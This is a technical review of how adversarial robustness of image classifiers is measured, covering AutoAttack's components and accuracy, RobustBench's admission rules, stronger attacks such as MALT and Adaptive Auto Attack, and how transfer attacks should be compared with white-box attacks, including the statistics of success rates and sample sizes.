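Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. They used a maximum-norm budget in 43 tests and a Euclidean (ℓ2) budget in six. For all but one model, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those.

Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, so the choice of images may explain small differences, but it cannot explain the larger ones. A defence by Taghanaki and colleagues on MNIST fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack failed to get below the published figure only for a defence by Qin and colleagues, where it left 52.84% compared with the published 52.81%. Qin and colleagues had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

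Much of the improvement came from targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, which by itself would have lowered the published figure on 45 of the 49 models. FAB alone would have lowered it on 39, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss on 21, and the Square Attack on 17.

Croce and Hein also measured how far each component could fall behind the best one on the same model. These are the largest gaps in their main comparison:

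| Component | Defence | Accuracy left by this component | Accuracy left by the best component | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues (2020) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.48 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD on DLR | Xiao and colleagues | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.90 |
| Targeted FAB | Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.84 |
| Square Attack | Chan and colleagues | 71.43% | 0.53% | 70.90 |

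The gap between the Square Attack and targeted Auto-PGD is even larger on a model outside the main comparison, a 2019 network by Pang and colleagues. With a perturbation budget of 0.02, the network's accuracy was 88.55% under the Square Attack and 0.01% under targeted Auto-PGD.

These failures are the main argument for a varied ensemble. Changing the loss was enough to break the 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues, but breaking the defence by Xiao and colleagues required a different kind of search, because the model's output jumps abruptly as the image changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for the images this model had classified correctly. The Square Attack did best because its random search does not need a smooth loss.

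### Which components do most of the work?

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, tested how much each component contributes on newer models. They attacked three robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and a fourth that uses Xiao and colleagues' method, adding the attack's components one at a time. The table gives the attack success rates over 1,000 images under the maximum norm, with a budget of 8/255 and random starting points.

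| Components | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 (masked gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| + targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% |

On the three ordinary robust models, FAB and the Square Attack together broke one image that Auto-PGD had missed, and they accounted for most of the computation. For the WideResNet, the two Auto-PGD components needed an average of 1,440 forward and backward passes per image, while the full ensemble needed 6,683. The Square Attack alone took about half of the passes and running time. On the model with masked gradients, the Square Attack broke another 96 images.

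Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two Auto-PGD components on standard robust models and saving the full ensemble for suspected gradient masking. They acknowledge that they tested few models and only part of one dataset. Croce and Hein's earlier results on the full test set support this recommendation for similar models. On the 15 most robust CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, the full ensemble lowered accuracy by at most 0.30 points more than targeted Auto-PGD alone.

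The two-component version would have missed more on some other defences. On one of the defences by Wang and Zhang, targeted Auto-PGD left 33.61% accuracy, FAB left 31.19% and the full ensemble left 29.35%. On an MNIST defence by Jang and colleagues, the Square Attack left 88.00% and targeted Auto-PGD left 93.56%. The two-component version is therefore reasonable for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, for instance when a researcher has to repeat an evaluation many times during development. It is harder to justify for a final evaluation of a new defence, because evaluators often do not know in advance whether a model masks its gradients, and unexpected success by the Square Attack is one sign of masking.

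### "AutoAttack" can mean several versions

In August 2020, Croce and Hein replaced the untargeted versions of DLR Auto-PGD and FAB in AutoAttack with targeted ones. Earlier AutoAttack results therefore come from a different ensemble, even when the model and perturbation budget are the same.

The public *AutoAttack* software (Croce and Hein, 2020) also includes AutoAttack+, a version that uses more computation. It keeps the targeted components and the Square Attack, and runs three untargeted attacks with five restarts each: Auto-PGD on each of the two losses, and FAB. At 100 iterations per run, this comes to 3,300 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries for an image that survives every attack.

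A separate version for randomised models runs only the two untargeted forms of Auto-PGD and averages 20 gradients at each step. Users can also choose their own components and numbers of restarts. If a paper reports only "AutoAttack" without specifying the standard version, the attack could therefore have included anything from two components to six. Since March 2021 the software has also supported the ℓ1 norm, which limits the total change across all pixel values.

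### How RobustBench uses AutoAttack

RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation in October 2020. Using the same attack for every entry makes the results easier to compare, but only if the attack works about equally well on all of them. Croce and colleagues therefore set three conditions for admission:

1. The model's gradients with respect to the image must not generally be zero. Some defences round the input to a few levels, for example, which leaves a gradient attack with nothing to follow.
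2. The same image must always produce the same output. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and if the predicted class can change between runs, robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
3. Classifying an image must not involve an optimisation loop. Calculating gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

RobustBench argues that defences outside its leaderboard's rules often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, but concedes that the rules could bias the leaderboard. It would relax them if a reliable standard test became available. Until then, AutoAttack's record on the leaderboard is weak evidence that it would work on the kinds of model the rules exclude.

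The RobustBench organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the figures a model's developers report. They also invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks, because defences could overfit to a fixed test. The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy from any known evaluation. RobustBench describes AutoAttack and defence-specific adaptive attacks as complementary.

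CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 is RobustBench's most commonly reported task, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). In April 2026, the top entry for this task was a WideResNet-94-16 from a 2024 study of scaling laws, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to that same network. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images was first, MeanSparse was second, and MixedNUTS, which combines two classifiers, was third.

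| Task and rank | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Best known evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1st | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 2nd | MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 3rd | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| CIFAR-100, 1st | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 2nd | MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
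| CIFAR-100, 3rd | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.91% | 41.80% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 evaluation, with 59.53% robust accuracy, had fallen to 36th place by 2024. AutoAttack still made that year's leader misclassify about 20% of the test images, in addition to those it got wrong without an attack.

The ranking follows the last column, so MeanSparse is second on both tasks even though its AutoAttack figure is the highest. A researcher who copies only the AutoAttack column would conclude that MeanSparse is the most robust model on both lists. For the 16th-placed CIFAR-10 entry, a network with a neural-ODE block, the stronger evaluation included a transfer attack. The network's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, and it fell to 64.20% when the evaluation added Auto-PGD examples computed on the model from which the defence was built.

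## How close does AutoAttack come to the true worst case?

AutoAttack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and for most models nobody knows how far below it the true figure is. One exception is an MNIST classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020), which has both an AutoAttack result and a proven minimum robust accuracy.

### A classifier with a bound on each side

Zhang and colleagues trained their classifier so that a verification method could prove that most test images have no adversarial example nearby. For changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, the proofs cover 93.32% of the images. Croce and Hein found that the classifier still labels 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so AutoAttack overstates it by at most 0.64 percentage points.

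MNIST has 10,000 test images, which divide as follows:

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| The classifier is wrong without any attack | 162 |
| AutoAttack finds an adversarial example | 442 |
| AutoAttack fails, but there is no proof of robustness | 64 |
| A proof rules out any adversarial example | 9,332 |

AutoAttack found adversarial examples for between 87% (442 of 506) and 100% of the images that have them, depending on how many of the 64 undecided images do. The proven minimum can also expose errors in other evaluations. If a transfer attack left this classifier with less than 93.32% accuracy on the full test set, the attack must have exceeded the budget or the evaluation must contain some other mistake.

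This tight result comes mostly from the Square Attack, which left 93.97% accuracy by itself. The best gradient-based component, targeted Auto-PGD, left 94.88%, so using it alone as the white-box reference could have overestimated robust accuracy by as much as 1.56 points. The original paper's evaluation left 96.38%, about three points above the proven minimum.

### Why large models lack such proofs

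An exact proof has to cover every allowed image. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Within the allowed region, some units are always on, some are always off, and the rest can switch. Each combination of on and off units gives a different linear function, and an exact verifier has to rule out adversarial examples for every combination that can occur. Twenty units that can switch give up to about a million combinations, and 100 give up to about 10^30. Verifiers can eliminate many combinations early, but not enough to handle large networks.

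Faster methods calculate a range for each unit and pass these ranges from layer to layer. They lose precision because they ignore some of the ways the units' values depend on each other. Suppose one unit has the value x and another −x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is always zero, but a method that treats the two ranges separately can conclude only that it lies between −2 and 2. This extra width builds up through the layers until the ranges for the final logits are too wide to prove anything.

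Training can keep the ranges narrow, but in 2020 Croce and Hein described provable defences as not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. The MNIST classifier is therefore unusual, and its 0.64-point limit does not carry over to ordinary CIFAR-10 or ImageNet models.

For those models, researchers can only try a stronger attack and see how much further accuracy falls. If it falls another 0.1 points, AutoAttack's error was at least 0.1 points and may have been larger.

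### Choosing better target classes

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, an attack that predates AutoAttack and uses the same idea as AutoAttack's targeted components. Each restart of PGD targets a different wrong class t and maximises the logit difference z_t − z_y, where y is the correct class.

A classifier with one input and three classes shows why this helps. Suppose the attacker can change the input by any δ between −1 and 1. The correct class leads class 1 by 1 − 0.8δ and class 2 by 1 + 1.2δ. At δ = 1, class 1 is still behind the correct class by 0.2. At δ = −1, class 2 is ahead of the correct class by 0.2, so an adversarial example exists.

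If an untargeted attack on the Carlini-Wagner margin starts to the right of zero, it moves toward class 1 and ends at δ = 1, where the classifier is still correct. It succeeds only if it starts in the left half of the range, so with two random starts it finds the adversarial example 75% of the time. MultiTargeted targets each class separately and always finds it.

Gowal and colleagues prove that one targeted run for each wrong class is enough to find the worst case for any model that is linear within the allowed region, provided the region is convex, as it is under the usual norms. The difference between two logits is then also linear, so a targeted search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. In their experiments, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks behaved almost linearly near the test images. The MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues did not, and extra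 random restarts helped more on that network than changing the target.

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the nine classes that AutoAttack targets are not always the easiest to reach. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) rank the classes by an estimate of distance instead:

$$\frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|}.$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead over class j, and the denominator measures how quickly a change to the image can reduce that lead. If one class trails by 1 and the norm of the gradient difference is 10, its estimated distance is 0.1. A class that trails by 2 with a norm of 40 has an estimated distance of 0.05, so it is the better target despite its lower logit.

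MALT calculates this score for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted Auto-PGD on the nine that score best. It uses none of AutoAttack's other components. On two ImageNet images that AutoAttack failed to break, MALT succeeded by targeting classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

### Choosing better starting points and settings

Adaptive Auto Attack, from *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* by Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), changes where each search starts. An earlier method gave each logit a random weight, moved the image in the direction that most increased the weighted sum, and started PGD from the new image. Liu and colleagues found that the weights in successful runs were not evenly spread. On some models, for example, good starting points tended to come from lowering the correct class's logit and raising the logit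 of the wrong class the model eventually predicted.

Their attack therefore uses random weights only in the first round. It records the weights that led to adversarial examples and uses the most common signs of those weights to guide later rounds. Before each round, it sets aside the images with the lowest loss, because later rounds rarely find adversarial examples for them. The share it sets aside grows from zero to 97%, and the remaining images receive more iterations. Setting an image aside cannot exaggerate the attack's success, since the image still counts as robust.

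*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) automates more of the attack design. Its software, confusingly also called Adaptive AutoAttack, searches over attack algorithms, losses, parameter settings and changes to the network that make its gradients easier to use. It first chooses the network change that helps Auto-PGD most. It then tests 64 attack configurations on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one configuration remains. Finally, it removes the images on which this attack succeeds and searches for a second attack on the rest, then a third.

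### How much lower does accuracy fall?

The table compares these attacks with AutoAttack under the maximum norm. A negative number means AutoAttack reduced accuracy more. The row for Yao and colleagues includes only their five adversarially trained models from RobustBench.

| Attack | Models | Points below AutoAttack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTargeted plus margin loss, Gowal and colleagues | 2 on CIFAR-10 | 0.01 on each | up to 200,000 gradient steps per image, against 1,900 for AutoAttack |
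| Adaptive Auto Attack, Liu and colleagues | 35 on CIFAR-10, 12 on CIFAR-100 | 0.02 to 0.46, average about 0.1 | on average 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes |
| Automated search, Yao and colleagues | 5 on CIFAR-10 | −0.02 to 0.08 | attack 1.6 to 3.6 times faster, after a search of 9 to 13 hours |
| MALT, Melamed and colleagues | 4 on CIFAR-100, 5 on ImageNet | 0 to 0.07 | 3.4 to 5.2 times faster |

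The MultiTargeted result is good evidence that AutoAttack missed few adversarial examples on those two networks. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted with the margin loss reduced accuracy to 44.03% and AutoAttack reduced it to 44.04%. The difference is one image in 10,000, even though MultiTargeted could use about 100 times as many gradient steps. The figures for the other network, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), are 53.07% and 53.08%. But both attacks follow gradients for most of their search, so they could miss some of the same adversarial examples.

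The difference is larger on the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues combined ordinary PGD, MultiTargeted and a mixture of the two, using up to 5.6 million gradient steps per image in total. This left 88.18% accuracy, compared with 88.50% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack's figure is at least 0.32 percentage points above the true worst case.

Adaptive Auto Attack beat AutoAttack on all 47 models, but by no more than 0.16 percentage points on 41 of them. The largest gain was on a model with almost no robustness, where it cut accuracy from AutoAttack's 1.35% to 0.89%. The next largest, 0.39 points, was on the network by Atzmon and colleagues, whose large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The starting point also mattered most on models that are difficult for gradient attacks. Liu and colleagues tested this by reversing the attack's preferred starting directions.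 Accuracy rose from 40.01% to 55.47% on the defence by Zhang and Xu, but only from 59.63% to 59.81% on an adversarially trained network by Carmon and colleagues.

The differences Yao and colleagues found on the five adversarially trained models could be due to chance, since results from repeated runs of their software had a standard deviation of up to 0.2 points. For these models, the search selected only variations of Auto-PGD. The time saving also disappears when the search is included. For the most robust of the five, the search took 761 minutes and the resulting attack took 226, compared with 818 minutes for AutoAttack. The search was much more useful on ten other models, where it found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. The defences of these ten models include masked gradients, random changes to the input and detectors that reject suspicious images.

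On ImageNet, MALT broke one to three more images out of 5,000 than AutoAttack did. It also broke every image that AutoAttack broke, so it missed none by leaving out FAB and the Square Attack on these nine models. This fits Melis and colleagues' finding that the two Auto-PGD components account for nearly all of AutoAttack's successes on ordinary robust models. When Melamed and colleagues ranked all the ImageNet classes instead of the top 100 on one network, the accuracy stayed at 59.84%. AutoAttack's limit of nine target classes therefore seems to cause little error.

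Yao and colleagues cite a larger gain from Composite Adversarial Attacks (2021), which searches for the best sequence of attacks and improved on AutoAttack by up to 1% on adversarially trained models. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the best known evaluation of MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 gives a robust accuracy 2.18 points below its AutoAttack result. AutoAttack's error is therefore typically well below one point for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it may be larger for a model with an unusual component, even one that meets RobustBench's conditions.

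A new attack can beat PGD without beating AutoAttack. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), for example, switches between losses during a single run of PGD. Combining cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner or DLR loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 or 1.39 points compared with single-loss PGD. AutoAttack already uses more than one loss, so the advantage over it may be smaller.

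### What AttackBench measures

In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues plot how accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows, once for the attack being scored and once for the best result any attack achieved on each image. The score depends on the area between the two curves, and an attack scores 100% if it matched the best result on every image.

With a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet under the maximum norm. These were the highest scores for that norm, but no attack reached 100%, so a combination of attacks would find smaller perturbations than any single one. The scores cover a range of budgets and average over several models, including an undefended one and one with masked gradients, so the missing 2.4% on CIFAR-10 is not the amount by which Auto-PGD overstates robust accuracy at 8/255. They also apply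 to Auto-PGD alone, not to the full AutoAttack ensemble.

On ImageNet, untargeted Auto-PGD scored 39.1% under the maximum norm in its original implementation, which used cross-entropy loss by default, and 97% in the AdvLib implementation, which used DLR loss. A single badly configured Auto-PGD run can therefore be a much less accurate white-box reference than AutoAttack.

### Random variation and sample size

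AutoAttack uses random starting points and random squares, so two runs on the same model can give slightly different results. Melamed and colleagues also found that with newer Python libraries, their ImageNet models had slightly different accuracies from those on the RobustBench website. On CIFAR-100, they saw Auto-PGD's success on individual images change by chance, so they counted an extra success for MALT only when its target class was outside AutoAttack's top nine.

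Published AutoAttack results for the same model give a rough idea of the size of these differences. Croce and Hein report 59.53% for the network by Carmon and colleagues, as do Yao and colleagues. For a defence by Zhang and Wang, Croce and Hein report 36.64% and Yao and colleagues report 36.74%. This 0.1-point difference is as large as the average gain from Adaptive Auto Attack, so a claim to beat AutoAttack by that much needs results from several random seeds. Croce and colleagues compare results across seeds for a few RobustBench models.

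The limited number of test images often creates more uncertainty than the attack does. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which still measures robustness with AutoAttack, runs it on 1,024 validation images. If a model's accuracy under attack is about 50%, a random sample of that size has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. With 10,000 images, the margin is about 1 point. This sampling error matters when estimating accuracy on new images, and it can make the estimate too high or too low, whereas missed adversarial examples can only make it too high.

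When two attacks run on the same images, much of the sampling uncertainty cancels out. The comparison then depends on how many images one attack breaks and the other does not. A lead of 0.2 points on 1,000 images is a net difference of two images, which a different random seed could easily reverse.

### When the error affects a comparison with a transfer attack

Suppose AutoAttack leaves a target model with 50.0% accuracy and a transfer attack leaves it with 80.0%, a gap of 30 points. If a stronger white-box attack would leave it with 49.5%, the true gap is at least 30.5 points. Any adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed would lower the white-box accuracy and widen the gap, so the transfer attack is still much weaker than the worst case even if AutoAttack is an imperfect reference.

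The same error is decisive if the transfer attack leaves 49.8% accuracy. On a test set of 10,000 images, the transfer attack has then broken at least 20 that AutoAttack missed, so AutoAttack's figure was too high. But Adaptive Auto Attack, which uses better starting points, might have broken those 20 images using the target's own gradients. Before crediting the surrogate model, a researcher should run a stronger white-box attack on every image that only the transfer attack broke, and repeat both attacks with different seeds.

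## How should a transfer attack be compared with a white-box attack?

Papers on transfer attacks use white-box results for three purposes, only one of which shows how much of the target's weakness a transfer attack finds. For that purpose, researchers must run the white-box attack on the target itself. The result estimates how many images any attacker could break within the perturbation budget, and so the most a transfer attack could break. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) makes this comparison between AutoAttack's success rates on robust ImageNet models and those of transfer and query attacks.

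Many papers report white-box success on the surrogate, which confirms that the attack works but doesn't measure how well it transfers to other networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran I-FGSM, a form of PGD that starts from the original image, on a ResNet-50 surrogate. The resulting images fooled that network 99.6% of the time, but a VGG-16 network only 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time.

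*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that success tends to be at least as high on the surrogate as on any target, provided the attack fits the surrogate best. Weak attacks can break this pattern, so the surrogate's figure is not a reliable ceiling. In Wang and colleagues' results, the one-step attack scored 49.2% on its own ResNet-50 surrogate and 54.6% on VGG-16, although ordinary mistakes by VGG-16 may account for some of the difference.

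The remaining use of a white-box attack is as a baseline. Researchers run a standard attack on the surrogate, transfer its examples, and measure how much better their new method does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that the measured improvement depends heavily on the baseline. In their benchmark, TA-Bench, examples from plain I-FGSM left the targets with an average accuracy of 91.58%, and a method called NAA reduced this to 72.65%. This 19-point lead disappeared when they gave both attacks a better optimiser and random changes to the input, which left average accuracy at 42.42% for the baseline and 42.60% for NAA.

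A fair comparison among transfer attacks can still leave the size of the threat unknown. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared its new method with five others on seven defended models. With one of the surrogates, the new method had an average success rate of 32.8%, compared with 29.1% for the best of the others. The new method would be close to the worst case if a white-box attack could break 35% of the images, but both methods would be missing most of the target's weakness if a white-box attack could break 95%.

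### Setting up the comparison

A sound comparison needs both attacks to face the same problem:

1. Attack the same target, including any steps that prepare the image. Li and colleagues resize each adversarial image to 256 × 256 pixels and crop it to 224 × 224 before giving it to a ResNet-50 target, as an engineer deploying the model would. For I-FGSM, including the targets' normal preparation raised their average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. A white-box attack that changes the cropped image directly avoids this loss, so it has an advantage that has nothing to do with gradients.
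2. Use the same images. A published AutoAttack figure for a whole test set cannot serve as the reference for a transfer attack on a selected subset.
3. Use the same norm and the same ε, and check the units. Guo and colleagues give their budget as 16 because they count pixel values from 0 to 255, so it equals the 16/255 in other papers.
4. State how much computation each attack used, including iterations, restarts, queries, surrogates and gradients per iteration. With its usual settings, the method of Guo and colleagues computes seven gradients in each of its ten iterations, so it uses 70 per image.
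5. Record which images each attack breaks, as well as the total.

The two attacks need not use equal computation. The white-box attack estimates the worst case, so it should run until more computation stops helping. A transfer attack may get worse if it runs for too long. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* that three attacks with momentum converged within ten iterations, and that further iterations did not improve transfer and sometimes reduced it. They recommend stopping such attacks early.

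An attacker who decides when to stop by checking success on the target gets feedback that a pure transfer attack does not have. Settings should therefore be chosen using other images and other models. Li and colleagues tuned their attacks on 500 separate images, then tested them on the models used for tuning and afterward on 15 new models.

Equal computation matters more in a comparison between two transfer attacks. Some methods average the gradients of several altered copies of the image at each iteration. Li and colleagues found that three of these methods did worse than simple baselines that used the same kind of alterations and the same number of gradients. Zhao and colleagues gave five such methods the same number of copies and found that the oldest, from 2019, transferred best.

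### What counts as a success?

"Attack success rate" has several definitions, which give very different numbers for the same attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an adversarially trained ImageNet model with a budget of 4/255. Of 1,000 images, the model classified 634 correctly without an attack and 276 correctly under AutoAttack, so it misclassified 366 without an attack and AutoAttack made it misclassify another 358.

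Suppose a transfer attack breaks 64 images on the same model, leaving its accuracy at 57.0%. The table describes the two attacks under each definition.

| Definition | AutoAttack | Transfer attack | Transfer result as a share of AutoAttack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate over all 1,000 images | 72.4% | 43.0% | 59% |
| Success rate over the 634 images first classified correctly | 56.5% | 10.1% | 18% |
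| Fall in accuracy, in points | 35.8 | 6.4 | 18% |
| Share of all images whose predicted class changes | 35.8% to 72.4% | 6.4% to 43.0% | unclear |

The error rate makes the transfer attack seem more than half as effective as AutoAttack, mostly because it includes the 366 images that the model misclassified without any attack. Leaving every image unchanged would give an error rate of 36.6%, which is 51% of AutoAttack's.

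The last row is a range because some changed predictions may only replace one wrong label with another, and the published figures do not show how often that happened. Djilani and colleagues define success as a changed prediction, as do Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) in *BlackboxBench*. For a robust ResNet-18, Djilani and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 25.32%, which is an error rate of 74.68%, and an AutoAttack success rate of 50.53%. These two rates differ by about 24 points for the same attack, so a success rate from one paper should not be compared directly with an error rate from another.

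Wang and colleagues measure attack success as the error rate over all adversarial images, including those made from images the target already gets wrong. Their adversarially trained target has an error rate of 39.7% under I-FGSM and 49.7% under GRA, a much stronger transfer attack. On the undefended VGG-16, the error rates are 36.5% and 84.6%. Ordinary errors may make up much of the 39.7% on the defended model. The error rate with no attack would show how much, so any paper that uses this definition should report it.

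Another solution is to test only images that every target classifies correctly, which makes the error rate and the success rate equal. Li and colleagues do this with 5,000 images but still report accuracy, because otherwise each new target would change which images are eligible. Zhao and colleagues also use 5,000 images, but select them using four undefended models, so the defended models may misclassify some of them even without an attack. Selection also tends to favour easy images, so the white-box attack has to use the same images.

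For comparing a transfer attack with a white-box attack, the most useful single number is the ratio of the images they break:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{white-box}}},$$

where each A is an accuracy on the same images. In the example, R = (63.4 − 57.0)/(63.4 − 27.6) = 0.18. The ratio is the same whether the researcher divides by all images or only by those first classified correctly. It tends to flatter the transfer attack, because any vulnerable images that the white-box attack missed make the denominator too small.

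### Comparing image by image

If AutoAttack and another attack each broke 358 of the 634 correctly classified images, they could have broken the same 358 images or had as few as 82 in common.

For the transfer attack that broke 64 images, the full comparison might look like this:

| | AutoAttack succeeds | AutoAttack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack succeeds | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Transfer attack fails | 298 | 272 | 570 |
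| Total | 358 | 276 | 634 |

The transfer attack missed the 298 images in the lower left, each of which has an adversarial example within the budget, and AutoAttack missed the four in the upper right. Together, the attacks found adversarial examples for 362 images, so the transfer attack found at most 64/362, or 17.7%, of the target's vulnerable images. Combining the results also lowers the estimate of robust accuracy from 27.6% to 27.2%.

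AutoAttack's worst-case scoring over four components gives it an advantage over a single transfer attack. On this ImageNet model, the difference between AutoAttack and its best component is tiny, but the choice of component matters:

| White-box reference | Images broken | R for the transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 324 | 20% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 357 | 18% |
| Targeted FAB | 350 | 18% |
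| Full AutoAttack | 358 | 18% |

A paper can compare one transfer attack with one white-box attack, or the combined successes of several transfer attacks with those of AutoAttack. If it compares a single transfer attack with the full AutoAttack ensemble, it should say so. The combined success rate of several transfer attacks describes an attacker with several attempts at each image, because an attacker who can submit only one version has to choose it without knowing which will work.

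The ratio also depends on the surrogate. When Li and colleagues ran their improved baseline with ten different surrogates, average accuracy under attack ranged from 32.74% with a vision transformer to 58.62% with Inception-v3. They therefore report the best, worst and average results across surrogates.

### How many images are enough?

For the ImageNet example, these are the approximate 95% margins of error for random samples, assuming that the model classifies the same share of images correctly in the larger sample:

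| Result | With 1,000 images | With 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack | ±2.8 points | ±1.2 points |
| 56.5% AutoAttack success rate | ±3.9 points | ±1.7 points |
| 10.1% transfer success rate | ±2.3 points | ±1.0 point |

A success rate measured only on correctly classified images has a wider margin of error than the same rate measured on the full sample, because it is based on fewer images. The model classified only 634 of the 1,000 sampled images correctly before any attack.

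When both attacks run on the same images, the margin for the difference between them depends on how often they disagree. Suppose one attack alone breaks b images, the other alone breaks c, and there are n images in total. The lead is (b − c)/n, and its 95% margin is roughly

$$1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

when the lead is small.

On one defended model, Guo and colleagues report success rates of 34.7% for their method and 33.8% for an older one on 1,000 images, a net lead of nine images. If the two attacks had different outcomes on 100 of those images, the margin of error would be about 2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 images and the same proportion of different outcomes, the margin would be 0.9 points, about as large as the lead.

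Zheng and colleagues tested whether 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, are enough to represent the dataset. They drew five random sets, measured the spread in attack results, and concluded that such a set is diverse enough for a reliable evaluation. This supports using one set to detect large differences between attacks, but it does not make a one-point lead on a single set reliable.

### Why undefended targets give little information

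When the target has no defence, white-box attacks succeed on nearly 100% of images. This ceiling shows only that almost every image has an adversarial example. The ratio R is then almost identical to the transfer attack's own success rate, so calculating it adds little information.

The comparison is more useful when the target is robust, because the white-box result helps distinguish a poor attack from a robust model. On the ImageNet model above, the transfer attack failed on 570 images. AutoAttack succeeded on 298 of these, so the transfer attack failed there because of its surrogate or its method. The other 272 withstood both attacks, and many of them may have no adversarial example within the budget.

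A very large budget can cause the same problem on a defended target. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so true robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall as ε grows. If it falls close to zero, the ceiling again approaches 100%.

### What the transfer benchmarks do

Four large benchmarks have tried to make comparisons among transfer attacks fairer. They differ in their images, targets and measures of success:

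| Benchmark | ImageNet images | Targets | Measure | Main use of white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 5,000 | 4 undefended models, 9 defences | error rate | transferred baseline |
| Li and colleagues | 5,000 | 25 undefended models | accuracy | transferred baseline |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 | 14 ordinary models, 3 adversarially trained | changed predictions | transferred baseline |
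| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 8 undefended models, 5 defences | error rate | check on the surrogate, transferred baseline |

None of the four main protocols requires a white-box attack on a defended target. The benchmarks can therefore rank transfer attacks but cannot show how close the best one comes to the worst case.

Averages over targets can also hide a failure against defended models, so results for those models need their own column. Zheng and colleagues score each attack by its average success over all 17 targets, and their best combination of two attacks averaged 78.5%. An attack that succeeded on 95% of the images against the 14 ordinary models and on none against the three adversarially trained ones would still average 78%.

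Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use a budget of 16/255, which they describe as common practice, and Li and colleagues use 8/255. Both budgets are well above RobustBench's 4/255. At 16/255, an attacker can choose among up to 33 settings for each colour value, compared with nine at 4/255. A transfer result at the larger budget therefore cannot be compared directly with a RobustBench figure, even if the target is the same model. If the transfer attack succeeded on more images than AutoAttack did at 4/255, the extra budget could explain the whole difference.

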